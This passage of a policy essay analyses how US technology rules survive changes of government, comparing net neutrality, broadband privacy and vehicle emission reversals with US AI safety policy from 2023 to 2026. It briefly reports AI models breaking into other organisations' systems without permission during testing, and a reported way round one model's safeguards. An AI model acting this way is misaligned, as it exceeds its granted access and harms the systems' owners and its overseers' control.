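Adam Thierer, who opposes heavy regulation of AI, reached the opposite conclusion in R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026). He thinks comprehensive federal legislation is unlikely because Democrats will prefer investigations and subpoenas to working with the White House, while states will keep adding their own laws. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) stresses that any bill has to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light rules, and sees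 an opening for a modest law. Smith (2026) takes a middle position in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, arguing that the patchwork of state laws will remain but a federal standard could come.

The record of past bills supports the sceptics. Brookings counted 298 bills relevant to AI introduced in Congress between 2017 and mid-2024, and none had become a comprehensive AI law. Public attention hasn't always led to legislation either. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) reports the journalist Casey Newton's warning that the argument over social media after the 2016 election never produced meaningful regulation from Congress. The mentions of AI in winning candidates' victory speeches, which Hendrix notes in *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* (2026), are therefore weak evidence that a law will follow.

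The optimists can fairly reply that a large new majority makes the old record a poor guide to the House, and perhaps to the Senate, but Trump could still veto a bill. With 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators to override a veto, and with 261 House seats, Hashim's highest count, they would also need 29 House Republicans. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether Trump would sign.

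The chance of a strong bill becoming law depends heavily on Trump's willingness to sign it. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that the House has an 80% chance of passing one in 2027, the Senate then has a 50% chance of finding 60 votes for it, and Trump has a 40% chance of signing it if it reaches him. The chance of a law is then 16%. If Trump were 80% likely to sign, it would be 32%. These inputs are guesses, and someone who trusts Hashim's account of the Republicans could reasonably choose higher ones.

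The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. Hashim says strong legislation is "much more likely" than before the election, and Thierer says a comprehensive law is not likely. Both would be right if the chance had risen from 5% to 30%. Hashim's prediction is easier to check because it names a type of bill and a rough date. Thierer gives no date and doesn't say what would count as comprehensive, so both sides could claim to be right if a modest law of the kind Londono wants passed. A better question is whether, by December 31, 2027, a federal statute will require outside testing of the most capable models before release.

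To estimate the chance that such a statute will be in force in 2031, a lab can multiply the chance that it passes by the chance that it then survives until 2031. If those are 16% and 95%, the result is about 15%. A guarantee against repeal would raise that by less than one percentage point, so nearly all the uncertainty is about whether the law passes. With an executive order, the uncertainty is mostly about whether it lasts, because a president can sign one at any time and the next president can revoke it in January 2029.

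## Technology rules that were reversed, and what firms did

When a rule is reversed, firms may stop doing what it required, or carry on because stopping would be expensive or because another government still requires it, so we can't predict their behaviour just from how long the rule is likely to last. Since 2017 US officials have reversed three well-known sets of technology rules, covering how internet providers treat traffic, what those providers do with customers' data, and how much greenhouse gas new cars emit. Internet providers seem to have changed their behaviour less than either supporters or opponents of the rules predicted. Several carmakers signed contracts to keep cutting emissions faster than the federal government required.

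### Net neutrality

*Net neutrality* is the idea that an internet provider should not control how customers use its network or favour some websites over others. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone and broadband companies, adopted net neutrality rules in 2010 and stronger ones in 2015. The 2015 order barred providers from blocking lawful content, slowing it down, or taking payment to speed it up.

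The FCC could make net neutrality rules only if it classified broadband as a "telecommunications service", which it may regulate heavily, rather than an "information service", over which it has little power. The president's party normally holds three of the commission's five seats, and the classification changed with the presidency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025), the FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, returned it to an information service and repealed the rules in late 2017, then reversed both decisions in April 2024.

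Courts had upheld the first two switches under *Chevron* deference, which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court abolished the doctrine in June 2024. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the restored rules on hold that summer and struck them down on January 2, 2025. The court interpreted the law itself, decided that broadband is an information service, and wrote that it could "end the FCC's vacillations".

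A new FCC majority could undo the 2017 repeal with another vote, but it can't overrule the court's reading of the statute. A future administration that wants the rules back will probably need a new law from Congress.

Both sides expected the rules to affect investment in networks, and they still disagree about whether this happened. The advocacy group Free Press reported in 2017 that publicly traded providers invested 5% more in the two years after the 2015 order than in the two years before it. Hal Singer, an economist who opposed the order, found that investment by twelve large providers fell 5.6% between 2014 and 2016. The findings differ partly because Singer left out items such as AT&T's spending in Mexico and the phones that Sprint bought to lease to customers.

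Neither total shows what providers would have spent without the rules. In 2017, George Ford of the Phoenix Center, a think tank critical of the order, compared telecommunications with other industries and estimated that the mere threat of heavier regulation had cut investment by 20–30% a year between 2011 and 2015. In *Testing the Economics of the Net Neutrality Debate* (2020), Christopher Hooton found that neither the 2010 nor the 2015 rules affected investment. Wolfgang Briglauer and colleagues compared OECD countries in *Net Neutrality and High-Speed Broadband Networks* (2022) and found that such rules reduced new investment in fibre by 22–25%.

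The US results tend to match the interests of the people who produced them. Free Press campaigned for the rules, and Hooton had been chief economist of a trade association whose members included Google and Netflix. Ford's estimate also depends on his choice of comparison industries, and it implies that investment would have boomed if nobody had proposed regulation. The study of OECD countries is harder to dismiss, but it compares countries that mostly kept their rules, while the US rules were in force for only three years. A provider that expects its cables to last for decades has little reason to change its plans for a rule it expects the next FCC to repeal.

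The evidence on traffic is clearer. Fangfan Li and colleagues ran a phone app that sent the same data over a network twice, once in a form the provider could recognise as a service such as Netflix, and once disguised. A difference in speed meant the provider was treating the service differently. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Deployed Traffic Differentiation Practices* (2019) drew on more than a million tests and found 30 providers in seven countries that did this, including the large US mobile carriers, which slowed video.

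T-Mobile began limiting video quality in November 2015, while the net neutrality rules were still in force, though customers could turn the limit off. The paid "fast lanes" that supporters of the rules had feared did not become common after the repeal. Providers may have seen little profit in them or expected the rules to return.

California also gave internet providers a reason to hold back. It passed its own net neutrality law in 2018, and the federal government sued to block it the same day. The state began enforcing the law in March 2021, after the Biden administration dropped the suit. AT&T then stopped letting companies pay to keep their content from counting towards customers' data limits. It made the change nationwide because, it said, the internet does not recognise state borders. The law firm Perkins Coie finds that the state laws in California and Washington influence what providers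 do across the country.

The federal retreat helped protect these state laws. Appeals courts have held that the FCC can't preempt state rules in an area it has no power to regulate, as the Congressional Research Service explains. By arguing that it had little authority over broadband, the FCC gave up most of its ability to stop California from regulating broadband.

### Broadband privacy

In October 2016, less than two weeks before the presidential election, the FCC voted along party lines to restrict what internet providers could do with customers' data. Under the rule, providers needed customers' explicit consent before using or sharing sensitive information such as web browsing history or precise location. Providers also had to tell customers about breaches and take reasonable steps to protect their data.

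Congress cancelled the rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets it quickly overturn recent agency rules. The Senate voted 50–48 and the House 215–205 in March 2017, and Trump signed the resolution on April 3. Most of the rule had not yet taken effect, so providers had spent little on compliance and had no working system to dismantle.

Within days of the vote in the House, Comcast, Verizon and AT&T said publicly that they did not sell their customers' individual browsing histories and had no plans to start. These statements were narrower than the rule, because a company can keep such a promise and still use browsing histories to sort customers into groups for advertisers. The Federal Trade Commission's 2021 study of six large providers, *A Look at What ISPs Know About You*, found that several promised not to sell personal data but let others use it and make money from it.

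For years nobody knew how much the Act's bar on "substantially the same" rules covered. The FCC tested it in December 2023 by adopting new rules on data breaches at telephone companies. Industry groups sued because the cancelled 2016 rule had also contained breach requirements. In August 2025 the Sixth Circuit ruled 2–1 for the FCC. The majority compared the new rule with the entire 2016 rule and found them different because the 2016 rule had covered much more.

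On this reading, an agency can bring back part of a cancelled rule, though probably not all of it. But the 2025 net neutrality ruling created another obstacle, because the FCC's main privacy powers apply to telecommunications services. EPIC's *Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs* (2025) called the ruling a significant blow. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, had hoped the 2024 order would lead to the end of location data sales without consent.

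Maine filled part of the gap with a 2019 law that requires providers to get consent before using or selling customers' data. The law has influenced national practice less than California's net neutrality law has, perhaps because Maine has only about 1.4 million people and providers can apply separate privacy settings to them at little cost.

### Vehicle emissions

In 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set greenhouse gas standards for cars and light trucks up to model year 2025, requiring improvements of about 5% a year. Federal law generally bars states from setting their own vehicle standards, but the EPA must in most cases grant California a *waiver* to set stricter ones, and other states may copy California's. Under the 2012 programme, California treated any carmaker that met the federal standards as meeting the state's, so carmakers could design one fleet for the whole country.

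The first Trump administration revoked California's waiver in September 2019, and in March 2020 it cut the required improvement to 1.5% a year, according to Autoblog (2020). California challenged both decisions in court. If it won, carmakers would have to meet one standard in California and the thirteen states that followed it, and a weaker one everywhere else.

#### The California agreement

In July 2019, while the rollback was still a proposal, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed on a voluntary framework with the state's regulator, the California Air Resources Board. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *California Strikes Deal with Four Automakers* (2019) put their share of car sales at 30%. The four agreed to cut average emissions by 3.7% a year through model year 2026, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Major Automakers Negotiate Emissions Agreement-in-Principle with California*.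 Volvo joined later, and in August 2020 the companies turned the framework into binding contracts.

The California Air Resources Board's *Settlement Agreement* (2020) with BMW applies the cuts to every car the company sells in the United States, not only in California. For small cars, the target falls from 157 grams of carbon emissions per mile in 2021 to 130 in 2026. California can enforce most of the terms in a state court under ordinary contract law. If BMW misses its targets, it has to make up the difference through projects or payments into a fund for electric vehicles, at prices close to those in carbon markets.

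In return, California agreed not to enforce its own stricter standards against the carmakers. They also got an extra year to reach their targets and more flexible ways of meeting them, as IVN reported. Improving by 5% a year from 2021 would have cut emissions by about 19% by 2025. The agreement's 3.7% a year cuts them by 17% by 2026, which is nearly the same result a year later.

The actual cut could be smaller, because the contract counts some electric cars as up to two cars when it calculates the fleet's average. A company that used this allowance fully would need cuts of only roughly 2.7% a year, or 13% in all. The California Air Resources Board was therefore somewhat generous when it claimed in *Framework Agreements on Clean Cars* that cars would get cleaner "at about the same rate" as under Obama. Even 13% is well above the roughly 7% that the federal rollback would have required.

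The contract also limits what BMW can do politically. The company may not challenge California's standards for the years covered or join the federal government in defending the rollback. It must also oppose such challenges by its trade associations, as far as their rules allow. Rodrik argued that firms that have invested under a policy will defend it. California wrote the firms' support into the contract rather than rely on this.

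A month after the carmakers announced the agreement, the Justice Department began investigating whether they had broken antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Autoblog reported that the department closed the case without taking action. The final contracts were separate deals between California and each company.

#### The carmakers on the other side

In 2019, General Motors, Fiat Chrysler, Toyota and ten smaller carmakers sided with the federal government in a lawsuit over California's right to set its own standards, KQED reported. General Motors withdrew on November 23, 2020, less than three weeks after Biden won the election. Toyota, Fiat Chrysler, Hyundai, Kia, Mazda, Mitsubishi and Subaru followed on February 2, 2021 (Shepardson, 2021, *Toyota, Fiat Chrysler drop support for Trump effort*).

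General Motors withdrew from the lawsuit while Trump was still president and before any rule had changed. It was reacting to the policy it expected from the next government. The companies that withdrew later said they wanted to "unify the auto industry behind a single national program" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Stellantis, Toyota End Backing of Trump-Era Fight on Emissions*, 2021). That reason would have applied just as well in 2019, so the election better explains the timing. But withdrawing from a lawsuit is very easy, and it doesn't show that these companies changed the cars they were planning to build.

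#### Tightening, then repeal

The Biden administration tightened the federal standards in December 2021 for model years 2023–2026, restored California's waiver in March 2022, and set stricter standards in 2024 for 2027 onwards. BMW's contract, which was designed for a period of weak federal rules, was due to end if the EPA imposed national standards at least as strict as those in the contract. If Biden's standards were that strict, the contract no longer bound BMW when the next reversal came.

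That reversal went much further than the first. In 2025 Congress used the Congressional Review Act to cancel the waivers that let California enforce its newest car and truck standards. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, had concluded that the Act did not apply because a waiver is not a rule. On February 12, 2026, the EPA repealed all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, starting with those for model year 2012. The EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) states that carmakers no longer have to measure, control or report these emissions, even for cars they have already built.

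The EPA now holds that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to set vehicle standards to address climate change. If the courts agree, a later administration couldn't restore the standards by writing a new rule, much as the FCC can no longer restore net neutrality. States challenged the repeal of the standards in March, and the case was still pending on November 19 (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*).

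After losing its newest standards, California fell back on older ones. Reichmuth (2026), in *Why the EPA Is Attacking California's Clean Car Standards (Again)*, explains that the state planned to hold carmakers to its 2025 limits on smog and greenhouse gases, which they already met, but not to its sales quota for electric cars. In June 2026 the EPA tried to remove this fallback too, by relabelling four more waivers, granted between 2009 and 2024, as rules and sending them to Congress for cancellation.

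A federal judge, Beryl Howell, blocked the move on September 2. She found that waivers are orders deciding a particular case, which the Congressional Review Act does not cover, and required the EPA to withdraw or correct the relabelling. The EPA had treated waivers as orders for decades, and Howell called its new position "irreconcilable" with the old one (Mindock 2026, *A federal judge just suggested that EPA's Zeldin may have misled Congress*). The injunction is preliminary, so California could still lose. A separate lawsuit concerns the 2025 cancellations.

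Carmakers have also followed policy in this direction. Ford, which signed the 2019 agreement, announced in December 2025 that it would take $19.5 billion in charges as it cancelled or scaled back electric models. It blamed weak demand, high costs and changes in regulation. Congress had also ended the tax credit for buyers of electric cars that September, so the emissions rules can explain only part of Ford's decision.

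In 2023, truck makers promised to follow California's truck standards whatever happened to the state's legal authority. Four of them sued in August 2025 to get out of the agreement. A firm may therefore sue to escape a contract with a regulator once its competitors no longer face the same requirement.

### Why some carmakers kept to the stricter path

BMW said in its contract that it signed because the lawsuits and possible further changes to federal rules left it unsure which standards would apply to its cars through 2026, and it wanted to make "long-term product planning decisions and investments with confidence". A carmaker takes several years to design a new model and then sells it for several more. In 2019 a company planning its 2026 cars had two presidential elections ahead of it. A car built to the stricter standard would be legal whoever won, while one built to the weaker standard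 might be hard to sell in fourteen states.

The theory of irreversible investment predicts this hedging towards the stricter regime. The hedge was more valuable because a firm that guessed wrong couldn't easily abandon California's market. The agreement also lowered the cost of hedging by offering targets somewhat easier than those California would otherwise have enforced.

But most large carmakers didn't sign, even though all of them had long product cycles and sold cars in California. The state itself described the commitments as consistent with each company's production plans, which suggests that the contracts partly recorded plans for cleaner fleets that the signatories had already made. BMW, Volkswagen and Volvo also had to meet European limits on carbon dioxide, so they could spread the cost of cleaner engines over two large markets. Toyota sold many hybrids and still supported the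 federal side, so clean technology alone can't explain who signed.

### Comparing the three cases

| | Net neutrality | Broadband privacy | Vehicle emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument of reversal | FCC votes, then a court ruling | Congressional Review Act | EPA rules, loss of waivers, Congressional Review Act |
| Cost of switching back and forth | Low for traffic settings | Low | High |
| Stricter rule elsewhere | California and some other states | Maine | California and the states that followed it, and Europe |
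| Had firms already paid to comply? | Little | Hardly at all | Yes, heavily |
| What firms did | Little visible change, apart from AT&T's response to California | Made narrower promises of their own | Some signed contracts, while others backed the rollback |

Carmakers had the most reasons to keep to the stricter rule, and internet providers had the fewest to keep to the privacy rule. Their behaviour fits this difference. But several of the conditions occur together, so the comparison can't show which matters most.

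AT&T's decision in 2021 helps to separate them. The company had invested little in complying with the old federal rule and could change its data programme cheaply, yet one state's law was enough to make it change the programme nationwide. A strict rule in one large market can therefore be enough by itself if treating that market's customers differently is impractical, though the Maine law suggests that a rule in a small market may not be.

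How a rule was reversed had less effect on what firms did immediately than on what could happen next. The FCC's 2017 vote left the agency free to vote again in 2024, while the court ruling and the cancellation by Congress both limited what a later agency could do. A firm has some reason to stay ready for a repealed rule that it expects to return, but much less reason once a court has ruled that the agency never had the power to make it.

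These three reversals are also a biased sample, because they are famous for the fights over them. They leave out rules that survived a change of administration with little notice. In 2014, for example, the Obama administration required backup cameras in new cars by May 2018. The deadline passed under Trump, carmakers complied, and hardly anyone treated it as a story about political turnover. The three cases therefore can't show how often rules are reversed, and repeal statistics are a better guide to that. To learn how firms usually respond, a researcher would need to track every technology rule from a given year, including the obscure ones.

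### What AI safety measures have in common with these rules

Some AI safety measures are built into the product, as emissions controls are built into an engine. If a lab removes texts on making biological weapons from a model's training data, it can't restore that knowledge by changing a setting, and it will usually sell the same model in every market. Testing before release is similar in one respect, because a dangerous ability found in tests for one regulator is present wherever the model is sold. A strict rule in one large market could therefore affect these measures worldwide.

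Other measures resemble an internet provider's traffic settings. A lab can switch off a filter for customers in one country and leave it on in another, or remove it everywhere the day after a repeal. For these measures, the mobile carriers' record is a better guide than the carmakers'.

Labs mostly lack the long product cycle that made BMW want certainty through 2026. A company that releases a new model every few months can wait to see what the next government requires and then adjust. Secure data centres are the main exception, so an agreement modelled on California's would probably appeal to labs more if it covered the security of buildings and hardware rather than the behaviour of a particular model.

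Labs face rules in California and the European Union, but a lab can weaken its safety policy and still comply with them. Carmakers could not loosen their own emissions limits, because regulators set those limits in grams per mile.

That number also made the California agreement enforceable. The state could add up a company's sales, calculate its average and state the shortfall in tonnes. No comparable unit exists for how safe an AI model is, and a contract that required "adequate" testing would leave a court to decide what "adequate" means. Even an exact number has to be measured honestly, and Volkswagen, one of the first four companies to sign, had admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars could recognise an emissions test and lower the car's emissions during the test.

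## What US governments did with AI safety policy, 2023 to 2026

US AI policy changed direction in January 2025 when the White House changed parties, as federal car emissions rules had after each such change. By the summer of 2026, however, the Trump administration, which had scrapped Biden's approach, was reviewing advanced models before release and had forced a company to withdraw two of them. This second shift happened under the same president, while his party still controlled both chambers of Congress.

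### Biden's order and its revocation

Biden signed his executive order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), on October 30, 2023. Most of it instructs government agencies, but it also placed two main duties on companies. Those training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government about the training, the protection of the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. Cloud computing companies were to report foreign customers who rented enough computing power to train a powerful model, once the Commerce Department had written a rule requiring it.

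The first duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. The duty did not restrict releases, so a lab could report alarming test results and put the model on sale the next day.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. Undoing a finished rule would have required a formal repeal or a vote in Congress. Because the rule was unfinished, Trump was able to end the reporting requirement by signing an order on January 20, 2025.

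Revoking an order doesn't cancel everything agencies have done under it, so Trump signed a second order three days later. In the text, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, he called existing AI policies barriers to American innovation. He told officials to review the measures agencies had taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy.

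### A new name for the AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. No statute set out the institute's duties, so the Trump administration could have closed it quickly.

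The Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute but changed its purpose. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that national security had been used as an excuse for regulation. CAISI would still test models under voluntary agreements, but it would focus on demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI models and resist foreign rules that burden American companies.

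The government continued to test AI models before their release under Trump. OpenAI and Anthropic have made models available for this since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do the same on May 5, 2026, as reported in JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* (2026). The government therefore had agreements with more labs under Trump than it ever had under Biden.

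### The order against state AI laws

With few federal demands left to remove, the administration turned to the states. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money.

A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration relied on lawsuits, money and pressure. Pressure can work before a bill passes. In *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, the privacy lawyer David Stauss told Bracy that the administration had helped defeat bills in Utah and Florida.

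### The June 2026 order on access to models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to a small group of partners. Officials then argued for weeks about how to respond. Roll Call (2026) reported that Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but postponed the signing that day because he did not support parts of the order. Officials had considered a 90-day review of new models and cut it to 30 days, according to a legal article on Mondaq.

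Trump signed the order on June 2. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to design a process with three parts:

- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability.
- A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
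- The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access.

Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The 30 days run until a model's release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. Several summaries incorrectly give public release as the end point.

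Trump's 2026 order differs in several ways from the Biden requirement he had revoked, although PPC Land, a marketing news site, described it as closely mirroring that requirement. Biden compelled companies to report on their models, whereas Trump invited them to hand over the models themselves. The 2026 order is therefore legally weaker, but it can give the government much more to examine. It is also narrower, since the test covers hacking but not, for example, help with biological weapons.

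### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department acted without a company's consent. It sent Anthropic a letter, signed by Lutnick, that required a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or its public version, Fable 5. This covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

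Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down. But an official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, a reason that had little to do with the technique.

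On June 26 Lutnick let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 he withdrew the controls altogether, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that the technology would reach hostile military or intelligence services (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned on July 1. Bove called the result a fragile truce (*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

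The Commerce Department relied mainly on a 2018 export control law for its legal authority, but it had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had concluded in three advisory opinions that remote access to software was not one. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it didn't already have that power.

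An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. Because Lutnick has withdrawn it, the courts may never decide whether it was lawful. The next president could then use the same power the same way, without a new law or even a new order.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news". OpenAI released the model more widely only after the administration gave what Axios described on July 8 as a green light.

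The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to a licensing system that is voluntary only in name. The Center is close to the Democrats, but the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026) on June 26, four days before Lutnick withdrew the controls.

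A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves AI releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House said it was not overseeing AI models, because doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The order's disclaimer supports this position. Just Security, a law and policy journal, adds that the order could not lawfully have imposed licensing, because it invokes no statute that would allow it.

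Both sides are partly right. The order creates no licence, but the letter meant that Anthropic needed one for eighteen days, and every other lab now knows that the government can turn a request into a prohibition within a day. I think "licensing in practice" fairly describes the situation of the few labs with the strongest models, although the Commerce Department is known to have used the power against only one company.

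The White House's voluntary AI framework is harder to plan for than a normal licensing system, which has published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. Officials said they had finished the framework on time but would not reveal its contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported a worry that firms that had no briefing may stay out because they know too little about it. In October, American Progress's *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved which models the framework covers and whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

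Sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. The omission is odd if the aim is to prevent irreversible harm, since a lab can switch off a closed model but can't recall weights that other people have copied.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

By September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission during testing, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" here refers to AI in general.

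The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. They promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, during both training and use, and to make sure the models do not hack into systems. Under the accord, internal teams, outside auditors and board committees are to check these controls. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, Mascellino reported.

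The industry helped write these terms. Franzen cites a Semafor report that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, started the discussions and circulated language that ended up in the accord. The text allows for later laws, and the signatories disagreed about how much more was needed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the solution, according to Basu.

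The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published some after a meeting with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
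| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee |

Outsiders can check most of these commitments, which makes them better than the undated promises of September. But a company can meet the second deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work. The companies also write the minimum standards themselves, and the last commitment is only to "aim" to hold a meeting.

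### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. They took more than two dozen House seats from Republicans and at least seven Senate seats, in Iowa, Kansas, Maine, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas. They had last won a Senate race in Kansas in 1932.

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will chair its committees. As Bracy explains, this lets them choose the subjects of hearings, rewrite bills in committee and issue subpoenas for documents or testimony. Several senators had already written to the administration asking for information about its secret framework. A committee chair can demand the framework itself and ask executives under oath whether they have hired the auditors they promised. The accord's deadlines fall just before and just after the new Congress begins, so the first hearings could cover them.

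The administration can resist a subpoena by claiming that a document is privileged or classified, and a court fight over the subpoena can outlast the Congress that issued it. Control of nominations and spending bills gives Democrats some leverage.

Trump also keeps his veto over legislation, as Revell notes. This limits the new majority more in AI policy than in many other fields, because nearly all AI policy consists of executive orders, letters and pledges, which Congress can investigate but can hardly repeal without his agreement.

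Democrats also disagree about AI policy. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to curb the development of superintelligent AI and pause data centre construction, while their moderate colleague Scott Peters has called the debate so far populist and short on facts.

### What survived each change

Several parts of Biden's policy outlasted his order, though not always in the form he had given them.

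| Part of the policy | What happened | What it rested on |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' reports on training and safety tests | Ended in January 2025 | The order, with no finished rule behind it |
| Testing agreements with labs | Continued, and three more labs joined in 2026 | Agreements between an agency and each lab |
| AI Safety Institute | Kept, with a new name and remit | A permanent agency, NIST |
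| NIST's guide to managing AI risks | Still in use, though the administration ordered changes to remove topics such as diversity | A 2020 law that asked NIST to write it |
| Rules for federal agencies' own use of AI | Replaced in April 2025 by rules that kept AI officers and checks on high-impact uses | Laws of 2020 and 2022 that require such guidance |
| Export controls on model weights | The administration stopped enforcing them in 2025, then used export law against whole models in 2026 | A 2018 export control law |

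The duty to report depended on the president's signature alone, and it ended completely. Most of the other measures were backed by a statute, an established agency or a willing company. This fits the finding that orders based on a recent statute are less likely to be revoked, but the content of the measures also mattered. The administration kept what served national security or its own use of AI and removed what it saw as regulation or left-wing politics.

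Staff are harder to trace than documents. Kelly's departure didn't end the testing, and the institute still had enough people in 2026 to negotiate with three more labs. But the June order gave the director of the NSA the main decision, which models to review, and left NIST with a consulting role. So a testing body can survive a change of government and later lose influence under the new one.

### Why policy turned in 2026

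Party control explains federal AI policy in 2025 well. Trump had promised to revoke Biden's order, and the institute's new remit and the order against state laws fit that promise. But party control can't explain why he began reviewing models sixteen months after the revocation. His policy of leaving frontier models alone lasted only slightly longer than the Biden order it replaced.

The models' abilities best explain the timing. The June order came less than two months after the announcement of Mythos and is almost entirely about hacking. It covers protecting government networks, finding and repairing software flaws, testing models' cyber abilities and prosecuting criminals who use AI to break into computers. Trump wrote in it that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations". The accord's promise about models that hack also came after such incidents had occurred.

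A model's abilities alone didn't decide which companies the government acted against, however. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, officials worried only about ability should have restricted that model too. Anthropic was then in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which may have made officials quicker to act. But hostility to one company can't be the whole explanation, because two weeks later officials also asked OpenAI, which was on better terms with the administration, to limit GPT-5.6.

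A change of personnel cannot explain the policy change either. Axios reported in June that Sacks was stepping back from daily work on AI, that another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was about to leave, and that Lutnick was gaining influence. A shift between factions inside an administration can change policy much as an election does. But Lutnick had renamed the AI Safety Institute in 2025 while complaining that security was being used to justify regulation, and a year later he signed the letter that took two models off the market on security grounds. Since the same official did both, something other than personnel must have changed.

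Public opinion is the weakest of these explanations for the June order. Pew Research Center surveys found that 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, and 50% in 2025. The public was already this wary when Trump loosened policy, so its wariness can't easily explain why he later tightened it. Concern may have become more intense in 2026, as the opposition to data centres suggests, and it may have influenced the accord, which came five weeks before the midterms. Officials said they acted for security reasons, though politicians rarely admit to following polls.

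Party still seems to have shaped the administration's response, since the administration chose voluntary reviews, secret criteria and pledges over a statute with public duties. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the June order as an attempt to reconcile opposition to regulation with recognition that the government could not ignore the risks. A Democratic president facing Mythos might have acted just as quickly but through a formal rule.

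The power to stop a release may also outlast the Trump administration, because some of the administration's critics object to its procedure but want to keep the power. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have restricted Mythos too, and asks Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

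### Britain and Canada

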